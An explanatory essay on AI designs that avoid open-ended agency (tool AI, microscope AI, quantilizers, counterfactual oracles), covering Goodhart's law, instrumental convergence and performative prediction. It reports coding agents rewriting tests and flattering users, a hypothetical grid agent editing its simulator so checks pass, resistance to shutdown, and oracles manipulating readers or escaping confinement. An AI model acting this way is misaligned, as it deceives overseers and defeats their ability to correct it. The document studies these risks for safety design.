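# Tool AI, microscope AI and quantilizers: AI designs that avoid open-ended agency

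## What danger are restricted AI designs meant to avoid?

Tool AI, microscope AI and quantilizers are designs for getting useful work out of very capable AI while avoiding a system that pursues a goal in the world without limit. Tool AI and microscope AI only supply information. A quantilizer can act, but it does not search for the best possible action. All three designs respond to the worry that people may give a powerful goal-directed system a slightly wrong goal, and that the system may then pursue that goal very well.

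### Agents, maximizers and proxies

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that such a system has beliefs about the world and acts on them to serve its goals. A large language model, the text-predicting program behind a chatbot, is not much of an agent by itself. Developers turn it into one by adding software that takes a user's objective, gets a plan from the model, carries out the plan and feeds the results back. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, speak of "goals" for any system that optimises an objective function, a rule that scores each outcome. Having goals in this sense does not imply having experiences or desires.

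A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score, which is the average score of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Real systems only approximate this. Tarsney's own analysis assumes that agents maximize expected score, but he calls this a substantive assumption. He doubts the usual argument for it, that any other way of choosing exposes an agent to sure losses that training would weed out. The maximizer is probably best treated as a limiting case that helps show what happens as a system gets better at search.

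The system optimises a proxy, the measurable objective that designers supply in place of what they want. Jessica Taylor gives an example in the abstract of her article on quantilizers, reprinted in *New paper* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked. In her example, a system has the task of winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. Its operators want profit in a market that still functions, but the objective includes only the profit. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, optimisation will often push the others to extreme values. If panic selling raises the trading system's expected profit even slightly, the objective sets no limit on how much panic the system may cause.

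Today's language models learn from proxies too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main methods. In one, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers the second model rates highly. In another, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Models trained these ways have learned to pad their answers and flatter the user, and coding agents have rewritten the tests. Scoring highly on the proxy without achieving the result the designers wanted is usually called reward hacking.

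### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to diverge from the real aim once someone optimises it hard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

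Suppose the trading system can choose among five plans. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Expected profit (the proxy) | Harm to others | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold cash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Research undervalued firms | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Trade ahead of slower investors | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Set off a crash and bet on it | 10 | 60 | −50 |

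Across the first four plans, profit tracks value closely (the correlation is about 0.9), so an analyst who had seen only those four would call profit a good measure of value. A maximizer chooses the fifth plan, which scores 1 higher than the fourth on profit but 55 lower on what the designers care about. A less capable system that couldn't work out how to cause a crash would have chosen the fourth plan and done some good.

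*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a simpler example. In one state, the observed and true rewards are both 1 − ε, for some small ε. In a second, corrupted state, the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. However small ε is, a system that maximises observed reward chooses the corrupted state and loses nearly all the true reward it could have had. Mixing in random moves does not help if most of the available actions lead to the corrupted state.

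This does not mean that every proxy is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target, but also that stronger optimisation does not always make the target worse. Much depends on how often the proxy is very wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that as very large errors become more common relative to very large true values, the link between high scores and real value first disappears, so further optimisation is useless. If they become more common still, the link turns negative and further optimisation does harm. In a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, described in *The Veto Variable* (2026), trained models showed a similar reversal. Their proxy score kept rising while their performance on the real standard, itself a fixed model standing in for human judges, peaked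 and then fell.

Most known cases of reward hacking are harmless, and designers can usually patch them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when the harm would become catastrophic. They consider a fixed objective that scores outcomes and ignores how the system reached them, and they compare two ignorant baselines. A robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless and safe. A superintelligent robot that optimises an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit it. "Catastrophe" means doing worse than a threshold V† set between these two levels. Their first theorem says that a highly capable maximizer stays above the threshold only if the proxy carries enough information about the true objective:

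I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy r̂ contains about the true objective r\*. On the right, p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and spread of the true value that results from optimising the best arbitrary objective. D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, here between two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. The factor 1/p appears because any one safe outcome may be out of reach, so the proxy has to identify many safe fallbacks.

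The size of the bound depends on the inputs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes. With more moderate inputs, such as V† at 0.5, the arbitrary-objective term at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or some 300 kilobytes. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is surely false of human preferences. An extension relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound can stay just as large, though they leave a fuller treatment to later work. The result clearly explains how an AI's competence could lead to catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence about how close actual training objectives are to causing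 one.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent that did nothing, or typed at random, would have left the grid as it was.

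### Why many goals lead to the same means

A system can also be dangerous because of the means it uses, whatever its goal. An instrumental goal is one worth pursuing as a means to something else, and some instrumental goals are useful for almost any other goal. Steve Omohundro argued this in a 2008 lecture, whose text he published as *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), using the example of a chess-playing robot. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains the example in detail. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that maximises wins has reason to prevent the unplugging. It also has reason to acquire more computing power and money, because both would help it win. It has reason to resist having checkers added to its objective, because it would then play less chess.

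If the chess robot can expect 1,000 wins by staying on, and there is a one in ten chance that someone will unplug it today, leaving the plug alone is worth 900 expected wins. Disabling the plug is worth 998 if it takes the time of two games. A goal of curing a disease or selling shoes would give the same ranking. There are exceptions, such as the goal of switching oneself off, which Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, sets aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

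Philosophers have since questioned whether agents are likely to seek power just because it would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help an agent reach a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In his view, arguments for the first claim do not establish the third. He accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but notes that he does not rob banks, because he has other values as well. He adds that language models show a good grasp of morality. When he asked one whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right reasons. That last piece of evidence seems thin, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what heavy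 training on a score will produce. The coding agents in the survey by Wang and colleagues rewrote tests whose purpose they could presumably have explained.

Tarsney takes a middle position. He proves that an agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not have reason to pursue power, under several definitions of power. He also proves that no such instrumental goal ranks every option an agent might face, so in many situations the theory yields no predictions unless the agent's final goals are known. Its predictions are better for agents with a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

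Resistance to shutdown has been tested most directly. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, grants that some leading models resist shutdown in some experiments, but notes that the most comprehensive of these involved no task in which the model could do significant harm. He also warns that technical fixes considerably reduce performance, a concern that applies to restricted designs too. Supporters of these designs can make their case without showing that catastrophe is likely, provided that resistance to shutdown is a serious possibility, nobody can be confident before deployment that training has removed it, and the restriction is worth the lost performance.

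### Three places to restrict a system

A designer can limit what a system is able to do, what it wants, or how hard it optimises.

Limiting what an AI can do means limiting its outputs. The simplest example is an oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box* defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The paper finds that even this narrow approach poses considerable challenges. Tool AI, which Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2012, also has limited outputs. It analyses data or lists options with their likely results, and people decide what to do.

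Developers can limit a system's goals by training it only to predict accurately, rather than rewarding it for effects in the world, and leaving people to decide what to do with the predictions. There is also an economic case for this division of labour, unrelated to catastrophe. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a predictor trained without anyone's preferences built in is at least as useful for every later decision as one trained with them. The advantage can reverse when turning probabilities into choices takes users too much effort. In microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, developers train a predictive model in this way, and people examine its internals to learn what it has learned, without acting on its outputs. The safety case assumes that training has not accidentally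 produced a goal-directed process inside the model.

The remaining option is to let the system act on an imperfect objective but limit how hard it optimises. Taylor and colleagues call this mild optimisation, and want a system that tries as hard as necessary but no harder. Marklund and colleagues offer some theoretical support with a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise an agent for moving away from a harmless default policy, and prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about the true objective can beat the default at some level of optimisation pressure. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and a good level of pressure exist, but not how to find them. A quantilizer is a specific design for mild optimisation. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random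 from the top fraction. Taylor proved a limit on the expected harm from this procedure.

Restricting a design in one place leaves the other two unrestricted. A tool that can only display plans may still choose which plan to display by maximising a flawed score, and a quantilizer's outputs can have effects as large as any agent's.

### Why "good enough" is not obviously safe

A simpler way to restrain the search is to set a threshold and accept any option that reaches it. This is called satisficing, a term that goes back to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of a system whose score is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is an expected score of 9. Once the system is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has reached the target and can stop. Capping a maximizer's score would not let it stop in the same way, because a maximizer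 with a cap of 1,000 paperclips still gains from any extra certainty that it has made 1,000. Taylor and colleagues imagine it spending all its resources on checking.

Satisficing is flawed because a threshold rules out only the options below it. In the trading example, a satisficer with a threshold of 7 may research undervalued firms or set off the crash, since both plans clear the threshold. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers them. Taylor and colleagues describe a system ordered to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that strategy may well meet the requirement. Nick Bostrom, who suggested satisficing for AI, acknowledges the flaw.

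A satisficer can also meet its threshold by building a maximizer. If a satisficing trader can write and launch other software, it can launch a program that makes as much money as possible, since that program will very probably earn the required amount. The market then contains a maximizer, even though the trader itself only aimed for a modest sum. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes later work on algorithms that bring the expected value of some variable to exactly a target. This rules out overshooting on average, but many different plans can share the same average, and some of them are bad.

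MIRI argues that quantilizers can avoid the delegation problem. In its view, handing over to a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize, because the move would be bizarre under a suitable trusted distribution. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. The two claims are compatible because all the protection comes from the distribution. Launching a maximizer will hardly ever come up in a distribution that imitates traders who place orders by hand, but it may not be bizarre at all in one that imitates software engineers, some of whom write optimisation programs for a living.

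## What is a tool AI, and how does it differ from an agent?

The idea of a tool AI, which reports options and leaves every action to people, comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2011 he was deciding whether the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) deserved donations. Its researchers wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent the right goals, but Karnofsky doubted that anyone needed to build such an agent.

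### A route planner for everything

Karnofsky tried the idea out on Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who was sympathetic to the institute, in a phone call and then six weeks of emails. In the transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he argues that if a computer can work out what would follow from each possible action, its programmers can have it report the results instead of acting on them. He had in mind something like Google Maps, but for any goal. One email sketches the program:

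1. Turn the user's request into a scoring rule.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score each outcome and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) compares a tool with an agent in its second objection to the institute's work, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints in full. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that score well, while an agent executes the action. If programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can leave out the code that executes. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing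 software allowed this separation. For example, Watson, the IBM system that played *Jeopardy!*, could just as well display its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

A driver who dislikes the route on Google Maps can change the settings and get another one. The program is not rewarded when a driver accepts its first suggestion, so it has no incentive to trick anyone. Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to data collection. A tool works with the data it is given and, if more would help, reports what to collect and why. People can automate parts of data collection once they have seen them work.

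Tallinn's main worry was the prediction function, which he thought hid all the potential problems. Predicting the results of any action in any field takes enormous intelligence, and he wanted to know what would stop such a system from causing damage while it worked on a very hard question. Karnofsky replied that the function was only a calculation on given inputs, like the complex formulas that computers already evaluate. Tallinn also pointed out that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent by writing a short "master program" that repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries that action out. His example was a loop that queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

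Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be dangerous and worried even more about a person using the tool to take over the world. They still disagreed about how likely the safe version was. Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, have no side effects and never help anyone build another kind of AI.

### Tool mode and the boxed oracle

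An oracle AI only answers questions, so a tool AI is roughly an oracle that people ask for plans. In 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that he thought of his program as a form of oracle, but in 2012 he distinguished tool AI from two common pictures of an oracle. In one, the oracle is an agent with dangerous goals that people hope to keep in a box. In the other, its designers have given it the goal of answering helpfully, and he expected giving it that goal to be about as hard as giving an agent good goals.

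A boxed oracle is safe only while its confinement works, because it still has a reason to escape. An oracle with a lasting goal of answering questions well may have reasons to influence which questions people ask next. Karnofsky's tool has an objective only within a single calculation, and that objective concerns the plan. It may misread a request and rank a bad plan first, but it has nothing more to gain after displaying its results. He therefore saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

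That argument depends on what exactly the program predicts, as a commenter on the reprinted passage noticed. The program could predict what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what would happen if it displayed the plan. In the first case, a persuasive description does not raise a plan's score, and a horrifying plan can top the list, where everyone can see it. In the second case, a plan that people would reject scores badly, and the highest scores go to plans that people will accept. The program then chooses what to display for its effect on readers, which is one way a system that only answers questions can still influence the world. Karnofsky's account fits the first kind of prediction, but he does not explain in his sketch how to guarantee it.

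### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argues first that a tool still has to search for plans that score well. Google Maps, for example, does not try every route. A designer would use a search method guided by a good estimate of the remaining distance, and the faster versions return a route that is only close to the best. Open-ended problems have far too many possible plans to list, so the result depends on which plans the search can easily generate. He notes that anyone can check whether a sequence of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took about thirty years to produce a program that could solve every position in at most 20 moves. A planner that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. Internally, it would look much like an agent,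 and its designers would need most of the same skills.

He also thinks the reporting step, "describe the consequences to the user", is less harmless than it sounds. A precise version would be more like "model the user, predict how well the user's beliefs will match reality, and select an explanation on that basis". This is a second search, this time over ways to influence what a person believes. If the program scores explanations only by their accuracy, it may give an accurate forecast that leads the user to do something terrible. If it scores them by how good the final outcome is, it may say something false because doing so leads to a high-scoring outcome.

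His third difficulty is that people can't check a plan they don't understand. The only justification for a pawn move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a tree of billions of positions. A planner might output a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reasoning that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers could require plans to be understandable, but the program would then need a way to score understandability, which is the same problem as scoring explanations.

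Yudkowsky also disputes the claim that software naturally gives advice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders, all without human approval. In his view, programmers usually involve a person only when that person's input is worth the effort of getting it.

In the discussion below the reply, Karnofsky made his proposal more concrete using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using fixed routines with no objective of their own. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the results looked safe, and carry out the policy by other means. They would automate more only after many successful rounds. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI can only score its own sensory input, so nobody knows how to give it a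 goal about the outside world. Its internal models could also take any form, so a fixed routine would have nothing recognisable to translate. Karnofsky answered that nobody could follow Google Maps' raw calculations either, yet its map makes the conclusions clear. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in a competition to recommend films for Netflix, which blended 107 algorithms and made any one recommendation very hard to explain.

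Yudkowsky shows that leaving out the execution step does not by itself make a planner safe, but he wrote in a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he did not mean to deny completely that tools might be safer. His point about explanations is strongest when the program learns to explain by being scored on how people respond. Karnofsky had ruled out this kind of training, but it fairly describes how developers now train chatbots.

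Karnofsky later moved towards Yudkowsky's position. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he explained that he had learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, and that it might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He had also assumed that people would generally be able to see how a system reaches its conclusions, but modern methods made this extremely hard. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

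### Reviewing a plan to cure a disease

Suppose a health ministry asks a tool AI for a plan to eliminate an autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. The tool scores each plan by how few people would have the disease after five years.

Some of the highest-scoring plans may be disastrous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that an AI told to reduce deadly diseases could succeed completely by eliminating all life. An agent might carry out that plan, while a tool would show it to an official, who would reject it and learn that the scoring rule was wrong. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, accepts that this is valuable, because the designers can correct the rule and run the tool again. But he expects them to need several attempts, since a rule that forbids killing the patients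 may produce a list of plans to lobotomise them.

This is the best case for human review, and it requires a plain description of what the plan does. Armstrong doubts that an efficient plan would look so obviously bad. It would be a series of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a long string of commands. The official would have to rely on the tool's summary of where those steps lead.

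An incomplete summary is more dangerous when the tool has searched for high scores. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 1,000 candidate treatments. Ten of them work by permanently shutting down much of the immune system, and they cure at least 80% of patients. The other 990 are harmless and cure at most 70%. The summary gives each treatment's cost, length and cure rate, but omits the patient's resistance to infection because nobody specified that it mattered. A treatment picked at random would have a 1% chance of being dangerous, but the tool displays the ten with the highest cure rates, all of which are dangerous. The official won't see the problem in the summaries, however carefully she compares them.

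In a similar example from Yudkowsky, a plan gets someone's grandmother out of a burning house but destroys her music collection. Whether the report mentions the music depends on whether the program counts its loss as worth mentioning. A report that listed every effect would never end. Karnofsky's procedure partly solves this, because the official can ask questions. If she asks how the treatment affects resistance to infection, and the predictions are good, she'll find out. Any competent doctor would ask that. Questions help much less with kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

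The ministry gets another chance to catch a harmful plan when it starts carrying it out. Armstrong imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would grow suspicious after the first deaths and stop. Similarly, a trial with 200 patients would probably reveal a sharp rise in infections within a year or two, and the ministry would abandon the treatment before it harmed anyone else. But if the treatment caused cancer twenty years later, the ministry might have given it to everyone by the time it found out.

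Armstrong argues, more pessimistically, that the tool will favour plans that people can't stop or won't want to stop, because a plan stopped halfway doesn't achieve its goal. This follows only if the tool takes people's reactions into account when it scores plans, as it does when it predicts the results of displaying the plans. But as a commenter on his article noted, a tool that expects people to reject "kill all humans" also has less reason to propose it. Such a tool would favour plans that look acceptable for as long as people could still stop them, and these include plans that really are good.

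People can sometimes check a plan without understanding it. A laboratory can make Yudkowsky's protein and measure how it folds, and a simple program can check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever or whatever wrote it. But this depends on having a cheap, quick test for the thing people care about, and there isn't one for the health of a population over thirty years.

Armstrong concludes that a tool AI seems only slightly safer than a free agent. He assumes a superintelligent system whose plans might affect the whole future of humanity, and his conclusion seems about right for that case. It looks too harsh for a system that proposes drug treatments to specialists who run trials, since the trials would catch many of its mistakes while the harm was still tolerable.

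### How sharp is the line?

Karnofsky distinguishes AI systems by their outputs, calling a system a tool if it reports and an agent if it acts. The main advantage of this distinction is that a developer can check it by looking for code that executes plans and for connections to the outside world. But the answer still depends on what one counts as part of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a 2025 paper, illustrates this with a thermostat. On one view, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs to reach that goal. Whether a thermostat qualifies depends on where one draws the boundary and what one takes the goal to be. A planning tool raises the same difficulty. If a clerk approves every plan within seconds, the program and the clerk together behave like an agent with a short delay.

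A second kind of definition is based on what happens inside the system. If a program searches for options that score well, perhaps it already has a goal. In *Superintelligence 16*, a reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, one participant argues that even Google Maps can count as having a goal, which is to make the pixels on the screen show the shortest route, regardless of everything else in the world. Much ordinary software would count as an agent by this standard, so the definition is too broad to separate dangerous systems from safe ones. The scope of the search seems more important. A route planner's model contains only roads and traffic, so it cannot find a plan that works by deceiving the driver, but a general planner's model would include the people who read its reports, so it could find plans that work by deceiving them.

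Other definitions start from goals and treat agency as a matter of degree. LawZero, an organisation developing a non-agentic system conceived by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, holds that agency depends on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It aims to limit the first two while making its system as intelligent as possible.

Four familiar systems come out differently under these definitions.

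| System | By outputs | By internal search | By LawZero's three pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Tool | Searches, but only over routes | Low on all three |
| Chess engine | Tool when it analyses a game, agent when it plays | Searches a huge number of positions | Clearly goal-directed, but can only make chess moves |
| Chatbot | Tool | No search built in, though training may have produced some | Intelligent and somewhat goal-directed, with few affordances |
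| Coding agent | Agent | Searches by trying changes and running tests | High on all three |

Several of these entries are judgement calls, because no single feature is enough to classify a system. A chess engine, for example, searches hard for moves that achieve a clear goal, yet it is harmless because its moves affect only the board. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues count a chess-playing AI as goal-directed. They do not count a language model that has only learned to predict text, but they think it becomes goal-directed when developers train it to follow instructions and earn high ratings. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning arguably makes language models more coherently goal-directed.

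A chatbot and a coding agent may run on the same model. The coding agent has more affordances because its developers have connected the model to files, a command line and often the internet. It also tends to score higher on the three measures in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which tries to define agency separately from intelligence. These are independent operation (how far a system can proceed without asking for clarification), goal persistence (how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails) and preference rigidity (how consistently it keeps the same preferences across tasks). A coding agent shows independence and persistence when it responds to a failing test by making a reasonable guess about the cause and trying another fix.

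Developers can move a coding agent back towards tool mode by making it ask for permission before each command. By Karnofsky's definition, each request is then a report that a person can refuse. The model's training and any goals it has acquired stay the same, and it can still search for a command that the person will approve. The restriction is also easy to remove, and commercial pressure may favour removing it, since *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) quotes the argument that more autonomous systems will be more economically valuable. However, developers may not need to choose one mode for a whole system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes general intelligence as a collection of AI services, so developers could decide separately which of them may act.

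## Can a system that only answers questions still change the world?

An answer changes the world when somebody acts on it. Google Maps and Waze only list routes, but *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that many drivers follow them, which changes traffic patterns and can make driving in an area much worse. That harm is a side effect, but a system is more worrying if its reward depends on what happens after people read its answer, because the answer can then affect the reward.

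### A forecast that starts a bank run

Researchers call a prediction performative when making it changes reality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers predictions that make themselves true as well as predictions that make themselves false. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's estimate of the chance of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the estimate to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

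f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts are exactly right once readers have seen them: 10%, 60% and 90%. Accuracy alone gives no reason to choose the calm one.

Suppose the AI's developers reward it with the quadratic score, a standard way to reward honest forecasts. The score is twice the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. A forecast of 10% gives 0.1 to a run and 0.9 to no run, and the squares add up to 0.82. It therefore scores 1.8 − 0.82 = 0.98 if there is no run and 0.2 − 0.82 = −0.62 if there is one. With a true chance of 10%, the average is 0.82. If readers ignored the newspaper, no other forecast would do better, and announcing a certain run would score −0.8 on average. A rule with this property is called proper. But readers do react, and the scores change:

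| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The best-scoring forecast now puts the chance of a run at 100%. That isn't quite accurate, but it scores well because it makes the outcome easy to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) warns that highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

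A system could learn this without anyone intending it. Suppose the developers publish its forecasts for many similar banks, score them against what happens, and adjust the system towards whatever scored well. If the forecasts vary enough, some will be close to 100%. Those cause runs and score about 0.89, so training makes them more common. If the system only tried small changes from 10%, it would settle at about 3% instead. It doesn't need to want to harm banks or understand why some forecasts score better in either case. Telling the public about the problem may not help much. Hubinger and colleagues note that a shareholder who hears that a price will fall is still better off selling, and the same goes for a depositor.

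Much depends on how the developers train the system. They could fit new forecasts to the outcomes that followed the last round, treating those outcomes as fixed, then publish the new forecasts and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this leads to an accurate forecast that nobody has selected for its effect on the world. In the bank example, the forecasts settle at 10% if the first one is below 60% and at 90% if it is above. The method can therefore still end in a panic, even though it removes the incentive to cause one. Large language models learn mostly from old text, which their own forecasts could not have influenced. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that such training rewards a model neither for considering its influence nor for ignoring it, so it is hard to know which it will do.

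A better scoring rule solves only part of the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some rule can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate. But such a rule must penalise errors at some probabilities exponentially more than at others, and no rule can do it for three or more outcomes. Even weak influence on the outcome distorts forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a case where the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If an event starts with a 70% chance and moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast, the best-scoring forecast under a quadratic rule is 80%, although the chance rises only to 72.5%.

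Some forecasts make themselves false by changing what people do. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), officials impose social distancing if a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid cases, and distancing then keeps cases low. If the forecast is 50% or less, they do nothing and cases rise, so no single number can be right. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one forecast for each policy: many cases without distancing, few with it. However, officials then choose a policy based on the forecasts and see only the result of the one they chose, so a forecaster may gain by making the better policy look worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) addresses this by making several predictors compete.

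### Scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two oracle designs that should be safe even if the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible message would lead its readers to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Perfect physical confinement would not prevent that release, because the oracle could send the message as its answer.

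Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. People ask for a number F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces an answer, o.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer from everyone. This happens rarely and is called an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real figure and gives a reward of −(F − o)².

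The oracle's answer affects its reward only when nobody reads it, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers. It still has a reason to answer well, because it must answer before a random process determines whether the answer will be erased. The reward is the negative of the squared error, so the best answer is the average. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, answering 6 always scores −4, while answering 4 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, or −8 on average. An erasure rate of 1 in 100 divides these expected rewards by 100 but does not change which answer is best.

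Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to forecasts. Once a forecast is public, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The table shows a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast.

| Forecast | Score if erased (profit is 6) | Profit if published | Score if judged after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
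| 6 | 0 | 7.8 | −3.24 |
| 7.8 | −3.24 | 8.88 | −1.17 |
| 10.5 | −20.25 | 10.5 | 0 |

An ordinary oracle, judged against the profit that follows publication, does best with 10.5, the only forecast that publication makes exactly true. The counterfactual oracle does best with 6. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if no one read its forecasts, but its published forecasts were still wrong, each 23% below the profit that followed, according to the formula.

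The main drawback, then, is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody heard its answer. This is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false once they have heard them. A counterfactual oracle could tell a city how many people a flood would kill if nobody had its forecast, and the city could then evacuate. But it could not tell the city how many people would still die if the city evacuated because of the forecast.

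The design also needs many erasures. If 1 in 100 answers is erased, collecting a thousand scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. During an erasure, people have to manage without the answer. They cannot ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. The question must also have a result that an automatic system can check. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is erased. Asking for a plan is even harder, because people can't carry out a plan they haven't read. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning, so its users never lose a real answer.

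Hubinger and colleagues also note that even a hidden answer could influence the world, because other AI systems might predict what the oracle would have answered and people might act on those predictions. They think developers would probably have to ask for predictions about a world with no powerful AI in it. A broader remedy is consequence invariance, which means that the training process never selects a model for the effects of its outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) pursues this approach for LawZero's planned Scientist AI.

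### Giving an oracle a short list of answers

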